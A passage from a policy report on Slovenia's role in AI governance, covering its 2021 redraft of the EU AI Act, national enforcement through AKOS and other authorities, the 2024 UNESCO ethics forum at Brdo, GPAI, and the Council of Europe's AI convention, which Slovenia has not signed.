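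Slovenia's text named image recognition as an example of general-purpose AI. A model that only recognises images would probably not qualify under the Act's final definition, which requires competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act therefore applies the term to fewer systems than Slovenia proposed, though it regulates large language models much more heavily.

### What survived

France held the next presidency, from January to June 2022, and began with the articles that Slovenia had not reached. In May it proposed replacing Article 52a. The Czech presidency then completed the Council's negotiating position, which ministers adopted on 6 December 2022. The Council and the European Parliament reached a deal a year later, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

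| Slovenia's change | Council position, December 2022 | Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI must infer how to achieve objectives set by humans | Kept inference; limited the techniques to machine learning and logic- or knowledge-based methods | Keeps inference; has no list of techniques, and objectives may be implicit |
| Exemption for national security | Kept, with defence added | Kept |
| Exemption for research | Kept | Kept, but does not cover testing in real-world conditions |
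| Ban on social scoring by companies | Kept | Kept |
| Wider exceptions for live biometric identification | Kept in large part | Largely reversed: threats to life must be imminent, and critical infrastructure is out |
| Crime analytics off the high-risk list | Kept | Kept |
| Insurance as high-risk | Narrowed to life and health insurance | Same as the Council position |
| Digital infrastructure and pollution control as high-risk | Kept critical digital infrastructure, dropped pollution | Same as the Council position |
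| No duties for general-purpose AI as such | Replaced by adapted high-risk requirements, with details to follow | Replaced by separate duties for general-purpose AI models |

Most of the changes therefore outlasted the presidency, some almost word for word. Parliament was mainly responsible for the tighter rules on biometric identification, since it had wanted a complete ban on live identification. The Council had already changed its position on general-purpose AI under the French presidency, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. ChatGPT then made it very hard to defend exempting the companies behind such models.

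### How much of this was Slovenia's doing

The changes that survived may not have been Slovenia's idea. The presidency based the redraft on the 18 written replies and the working party's discussions, and did not record which government had asked for each change. Any presidency would probably have added an exemption for national security, because governments closely guard their powers in that area. The same may be true of the narrower definition, since ministers had asked in October for more work on definitions.

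Most of the requests that the progress report attributes to "many delegations" concern parts of the law that Slovenia did not get to. Governments wanted clearer requirements for high-risk systems and fewer conflicts with existing laws, such as data protection law. Some also objected to the Commission's demand that training data be "free of errors and complete", a standard that almost no real data set meets. This objection succeeded under later presidencies, and the final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible".

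Slovenia clearly chose the pace and order of work. It held frequent meetings, gave ministers a session on this law alone, and circulated a partial text instead of just passing comments on to France. In the text itself, Article 52a is the part most likely to reflect Slovenia's own judgement, because the next presidency replaced it within six months. But other governments may have supported it in 2021 and then changed their minds.

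### Slovenia as an enforcer

Slovenia now has to enforce the AI Act, which it helped to draft. The EU gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their supervisory authorities. Most were going to miss the deadline, according to *AI companies in Slovenia to face four regulatory authorities, telecom head says* (Newman, 2025), and Slovenia missed it too. The Ministry of Digital Transformation published a draft law in March (Kovac, 2025), but the government approved the bill only on 21 August (Government of Slovenia, *164th regular session of the Government of the Republic of Slovenia*, 2025). The resulting law has applied since November 2025.

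It names five supervisory authorities, one more than the telecoms regulator's head had expected that July. The regulator, the Agency for Communication Networks and Services (AKOS), has the largest share of the supervision. AKOS's *Supervision of AI systems* lists its areas, which include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, recruitment, decisions on public benefits, and the handling of emergency calls. AKOS also enforces the transparency rules. The other four are the Bank of Slovenia, the Insurance Supervision Agency, the Market Inspectorate and the Information Commissioner, who is responsible for data protection.

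AKOS is also the contact point for the EU, coordinates the other authorities and has to set up sandboxes where companies can test new systems. In *The Agency takes on competences in the field of artificial intelligence*, AKOS counted Slovenia among the EU's leading states in implementing the Act. That is fair with regard to legislation, since many governments were late. But AKOS had not yet created a separate unit for the work, and it is too early to tell how active any of the authorities will be, according to *AI laws and regulation in Slovenia*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

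The EU has since given them more time through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The makers of the skin-cancer scanner therefore have until August 2028 to comply. The delay helps a small regulator that still has to hire and train staff, but people whom a recruitment system wrongly rejects must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

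AKOS already has some rules to enforce. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are AI, and companies have had to label deepfakes, according to Primorske novice's *V EU odslej obvezno označevanje z umetno inteligenco ustvarjenih vsebin* (2026). Providers of older systems that generate text, images or sound had until 2 December to meet the labelling rules. Bans on AI that creates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent took effect the same day.

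The exemptions in the 2021 redraft are still controversial in Slovenia. According to EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough*, the Slovenian campaign group Danes je nov dan wants stricter national safeguards to close the gaps for national security and policing. The EU law allows such safeguards. For example, each state decides whether its police may use live biometric identification at all.

The government instead emphasises competitiveness. On 13 November 2026, EU leaders met in Dublin for their first AI summit, where they heard from Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*). Janša said on arrival that regulation must be "reasonable" so that Europe does not lose its competitive advantages (siol.net, *Slovenija po Janševih besedah za razumno regulacijo umetne inteligence*). On the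 same day, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, called for tough regulation (Teraz.sk, 2026, *Fico*).

"Reasonable" could describe almost any policy and does not identify a rule that Slovenia would relax. Janša was also prime minister during the 2021 presidency, when Slovenia proposed changing the AI Act to exempt makers of general-purpose AI but extend the ban on social scoring to every company in Europe.

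## The UNESCO ethics forum in Kranj and Slovenia's work in GPAI, the OECD and the Council of Europe

In November 2021, the same month Slovenia circulated its redraft of the AI Act, UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. IRCAI had consulted experts on the draft Recommendation the year before. Unlike the AI Act, which became a law with fines, the Recommendation is not legally binding, and neither is most of what Slovenia has worked on outside the EU. The main exception is a Council of Europe treaty on AI, which a Slovenian helped prepare but Slovenia itself has not signed.

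### What UNESCO asks of governments

The Recommendation is about 50 pages long. It begins with values, such as human dignity and care for the environment, and principles, such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. The rest is mostly advice to governments on education, health, culture, the economy and other fields. A few passages are more pointed, stating that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance and that people should not leave life-and-death decisions to machines. All 193 member states accepted the text, probably more easily because UNESCO cannot penalise a state that ignores it. Members only have to report from time to time on what they have done.

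UNESCO has two tools for putting the principles into practice. One, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, is for assessing a whole country. A national team answers questions about the country's laws, institutions, research, schools, economy and infrastructure, consults people outside government, and writes a report on the gaps. The team might find, for example, that the country has a good data protection law but no authority with the skills to inspect an algorithm.

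The Ethical Impact Assessment examines a single system. Suppose a ministry wants to buy software that ranks applicants for social housing. Before the purchase, officials would ask who could be harmed, whether the data represent all applicants, how a rejected family could challenge the result, and what the public would be told about it. They would ask these questions again once the software was in use.

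Both tools depend heavily on the honesty of the people who use them. A government largely assesses itself, though with UNESCO's help, and the ministry that wants the software answers the questions about it.

By February 2024, Slovenia was one of about 50 countries taking part in the readiness assessment, and another 150 were expected to join soon, according to the Government of Slovenia's *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant*. That would bring the total to 200, but UNESCO has only 194 members. The assessment is probably most useful to governments that have no AI law and need a list of things to do, whereas Slovenia was about to get a much more detailed list from the AI Act.

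### Two days at Brdo

UNESCO discusses progress on the Recommendation at its Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. The Czech Republic hosted the first in 2022, and Slovenia hosted the second on 5 and 6 February 2024 at the Brdo Congress Centre near Kranj, a town north of Ljubljana. The Ministry of Digital Transformation organised the event under UNESCO's patronage, and more than 600 people from almost 70 countries attended, according to the Government of Slovenia's *Slovenia hosts the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The government's reports on the forum don't include its cost or how the government and UNESCO shared it.

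The first morning covered the readiness assessment. Representatives of 15 countries, including Senegal, Vietnam and the United States, described their progress. Jamaica had put three people under 30 on its working group. In Romania, companies could also consult the AI adviser in the prime minister's office, which helped the government learn what they and the public needed.

UNESCO also presented its Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory, a website it was building with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and the International Telecommunication Union. The observatory collects the readiness reports, examples of good practice, and research on AI governance. Its value depends on how candid the reports are. If governments publish their weaknesses, a ministry in one country can learn from another's mistakes, and campaigners can use their own government's report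 to hold it to account.

Much of the benefit to Slovenia came from meetings outside the forum's programme. According to the Government of Slovenia's *Humanity 5.0 without neglect is our biggest and most difficult challenge*, the minister for digital transformation, Emilija Stojmenova Duh, met separately with the UN's technology envoy, the head of the Council of Europe, and ministers or senior officials from Spain, the Netherlands, Chile, Gabon, Saudi Arabia and the United States. A minister from a country of two million would normally need months of travel to meet so many officials. The government did not announce any agreements from these meetings.

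### A pledge that nobody checks

The forum's best-known result was an agreement between UNESCO and eight signatories: Microsoft, Mastercard, Lenovo, LG AI Research, Salesforce, Telefónica, the food-technology firm INNIT, and GSMA, an association of mobile phone operators. They signed on the second day, according to *Major tech companies commit to UNESCO framework for ethical AI* (2024), a report by Slovenia's press agency, STA.

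The signatories promised to build the Recommendation's values and principles into the AI they design and use. According to *AI Ethics*, UNESCO's press release on the agreement, the companies are to carry out due diligence by looking for harmful effects of their systems and acting in time to prevent, reduce or remedy them. They should test new systems before releasing them. The agreement also calls for ways to assess and reduce risks after release, because systems on the market keep changing.

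UNESCO overstated the agreement's force by writing that it "compels" the companies to play their full part in guaranteeing human rights. The press release names no auditor, deadline, reporting duty or penalty, and it ties the companies' due diligence to domestic law, which they have to obey anyway. UNESCO also called the agreement companies' first engagement with the United Nations in this area, but executives from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined a UN advisory body on AI as individuals the previous October.

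The pledge carries no reporting duty, so it is hard to tell what it has changed. Microsoft, for example, promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish an annual report on responsible AI. The first report came out in May 2024, three months after the forum, but because of that earlier promise it cannot be attributed to the agreement with UNESCO. A fair test would need a list of what each company did before February 2024 and what it has done since, preferably compiled by someone the companies do not pay.

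Most of the companies that mattered most, including Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, also did not sign the pledge. Two signatories, Microsoft and Telefónica, chair UNESCO's Business Council for Ethics of AI, whose tasks include helping to design and carry out the Ethical Impact Assessment. There is good reason to involve them because their engineers know how such systems work, but they are also helping to design an assessment of their own products.

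Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, called the forum "a catalyst for action" and more than a single conference. As evidence that such forums produce more than statements, UNESCO could point to the 50 or so countries working with the Recommendation just over two years after its adoption. A ready-made method and some outside help are useful to a government with few AI specialists. But this evidence concerns states, and it is much weaker support for the company pledge, which has no equivalent of the readiness report.

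Thailand hosted the third forum in Bangkok in June 2025, where UNESCO launched a network of the public authorities that supervise AI. The network could be of more practical use to Slovenia than another declaration, because AKOS, the telecoms regulator that now enforces much of the AI Act, has little experience of inspecting AI and could learn from authorities that have more. However, the Recommendation's reach is about to shrink, because the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

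### A founder of GPAI

Slovenia worked with a smaller, more select group in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Canada and France had promoted the partnership since 2018 as a way for governments to get practical advice from experts. It began on 15 June 2020 with 15 members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

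Slovenia was the smallest founding member of GPAI, and the only other EU countries among the founders were the EU's three largest economies. The JSI's work on the OECD's AI observatory, which the government was advertising that spring, probably helped Slovenia become a founder.

Ministers set GPAI's general direction, and the experts did most of the work in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Two centres, in Montreal and Paris, supported their projects, and the OECD provided the secretariat. The experts wrote reports and tried out ideas, but members did not have to adopt them.

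Maja Bogataj Jančič, a copyright lawyer from Ljubljana, chaired GPAI's data governance group with Jeni Tennison of Britain's Open Data Institute. One of the group's projects was on data trusts, in which an independent steward manages data on behalf of the people it comes from. A city's residents, for instance, could let a trust hold their travel records, and the trust would decide which researchers could train a model on them and on what terms. The idea suits a country that wants to collect more data in its own language without simply handing it to large companies, though GPAI's work did not oblige Slovenia or anyone else to set up a trust.

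GPAI overlapped with the OECD from the start, and in July 2024 the two merged their AI work. The combined partnership kept the GPAI name and had 44 members, including every OECD country. Being a founder distinguishes Slovenia less among 44 members than it did among 15. But because Slovenia already belonged to both bodies, its small ministry now has fewer separate meetings to staff.

Slovenia's standing in the merged partnership probably comes more from what its researchers supply, above all the news data behind the OECD's incident monitor, than from joining early. Few other countries have an institute whose software the OECD uses every day.

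### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg. It is not part of the EU, unlike the Council of the European Union, which Slovenia chaired in 2021. In September 2019 its member governments set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to find out whether the world needed a legal framework for AI based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

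CAHAI first met from 18 to 20 November 2019 and elected Gregor Strojin of Slovenia as chair for one year, renewable once, according to the Council of Europe's *Abriged Meeting Report* (2019). Peggy Valcke of Belgium became vice-chair. Strojin was still chair on 11 October 2021, when he opened a working group's last meeting, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021). He therefore led the committee for nearly all of its two years, including the months when Slovenia was also leading work on the AI Act in the Council of the EU.

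The committee started by mapping the risks of AI and the laws that already applied to it. The delegates had not yet agreed on what kind of legal framework would be best, or even whether to define AI. Strojin chaired the full meetings and led the bureau, a small group of members who prepared the work between meetings. Three working groups then dealt with policy, public consultation and law. Valcke and an Italian, Riccardo Villa, chaired the legal group, which drafted the elements of a possible treaty.

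A chair can keep 47 governments talking (Russia was still a member) and decide when a disagreement has gone on long enough, but it is much harder to trace a particular sentence to the chair. Slovenia contributed a chair whom the other governments trusted, and Strojin's role was not to promote Slovenian policy.

In December 2021 CAHAI recommended a binding treaty whose rules would cover both public bodies and private companies. It wanted people affected by AI decisions to be able to challenge them, and suggested that states consider banning or suspending some uses, such as social scoring that decides who gets essential services.

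A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the treaty from 2022 under a Swiss chair, Thomas Schneider, who had served in Strojin's bureau. Slovenia's own voice mattered less because, as EU Monitor notes, the European Commission negotiated for the EU. The Council of Europe adopted the treaty, formally a framework convention, on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

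The convention is weaker than the 2021 proposals. It bans no particular use of AI and only requires states to consider whether bans are needed. States may exempt activities that protect national security, and the convention does not cover national defence. Its obligations apply in full to public authorities, but each state chooses whether to apply them directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose direct application and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU will apply the rules to companies through the AI Act.

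### Why Slovenia has not signed

By 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories. Slovenia, which had supplied CAHAI's chair, had not signed, and neither had any other EU member state. The EU itself signed in September 2024 and ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission submitted proposal for a Council Decision*, the Commission had argued that the EU has exclusive competence, meaning that only the EU may conclude the agreement. Agreements that the EU concludes bind its member states, so the convention will apply to Slovenia through EU law.

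The convention is not in force yet. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and then at least three months must pass. As of late October, only the EU had ratified it, and the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The convention therefore cannot take effect before February 2027, and will probably take longer.

The EU's approach makes the threshold harder to reach, because if its 27 states do not ratify separately, the three ratifications must come from the other 19 members. Fifteen of those have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, so the convention is still viable, but their parliaments now decide when it takes effect.

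Even then, little would change for people in Slovenia. The proposed EU decision, reproduced by EU Monitor, would apply the convention within the EU "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. A Slovenian wrongly rejected by a recruitment system would still rely on the AI Act and the authorities that enforce it. The convention matters more in countries without such a law, if they ratify it.

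### International targets and the missing diplomats

The National Programme's ninth objective was devoted to international cooperation. NSAI 2030 also has an objective for international cooperation, in which the Government of Slovenia lists the problems it still faces. The table shows the National Programme's targets beside the most closely related problems.

| National Programme's target for 2025 | Problem listed in NSAI 2030 |
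|---|---|
| A working group for the EU's AI plan, and involvement in OECD working groups | Ministries and institutions in international forums do not coordinate |
| Support for 10 experts, at five meetings each | Too little money and institutional capacity; too few Slovenians at international AI events |
| Four cases of cooperation between ministries and IRCAI | No long-term strategy connecting research, business, diplomacy and security |
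| Three cases of cooperation with like-minded countries | Cooperation is hard to sustain when political priorities change |
| One set of promotional material | Too little promotion and export of Slovenian AI |
| No target | No permanent representatives in key international and standards organisations |

Slovenia could have met all these targets and still had all the problems. For example, a ministry can send people on fifty trips to meetings without having anyone who follows a negotiation from beginning to end. The targets also have little to do with Slovenia's main successes. Strojin became chair of CAHAI and Slovenia helped to found GPAI before the government adopted the programme, and no indicator covered hosting a world forum.

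The lack of permanent representatives is probably the most damaging of these weaknesses. Treaties and technical standards take years, and delegates gain influence by knowing the earlier drafts and the other delegates. Schneider, who took over the treaty work, was a career official in charge of international affairs at Switzerland's communications office. Slovenia has relied more on a few capable individuals, such as Strojin, Bogataj Jančič and Grobelnik. This is cheap and has worked well, but a post that depends on one person may disappear when that person leaves.

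In NSAI 2030, the government nevertheless aims for a "leading role" in selected bodies, naming the OECD's AI observatory, GPAI, UNESCO's work on the Recommendation, and the organisations that write technical standards. It also wants to create a Central European AI hub for joint research, and to argue internationally for workers' rights, cultural diversity, copyright and the integrity of the media. These are a lot of commitments for a state that says it lacks the people and money to take part properly in existing initiatives. The document also presents GPAI and the OECD's AI work as separate initiatives, although they had merged 18 months earlier.

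The strategy cites the forum at Brdo and Slovenia's place among the first EU states to sign a declaration on AI cooperation in 2018 as proof of what the country can do. The forum is good evidence, but the early signature proves little because 25 European countries signed the declaration on the same day.

A more realistic plan would choose one or two organisations and pay for a permanent expert in each. Standards bodies would be a sensible choice, because companies will use technical standards to show that they comply with the AI Act, and few small countries can afford to send people to the meetings. That choice now falls to Janša's government, but none of the six groups in his new AI council deals with international work.
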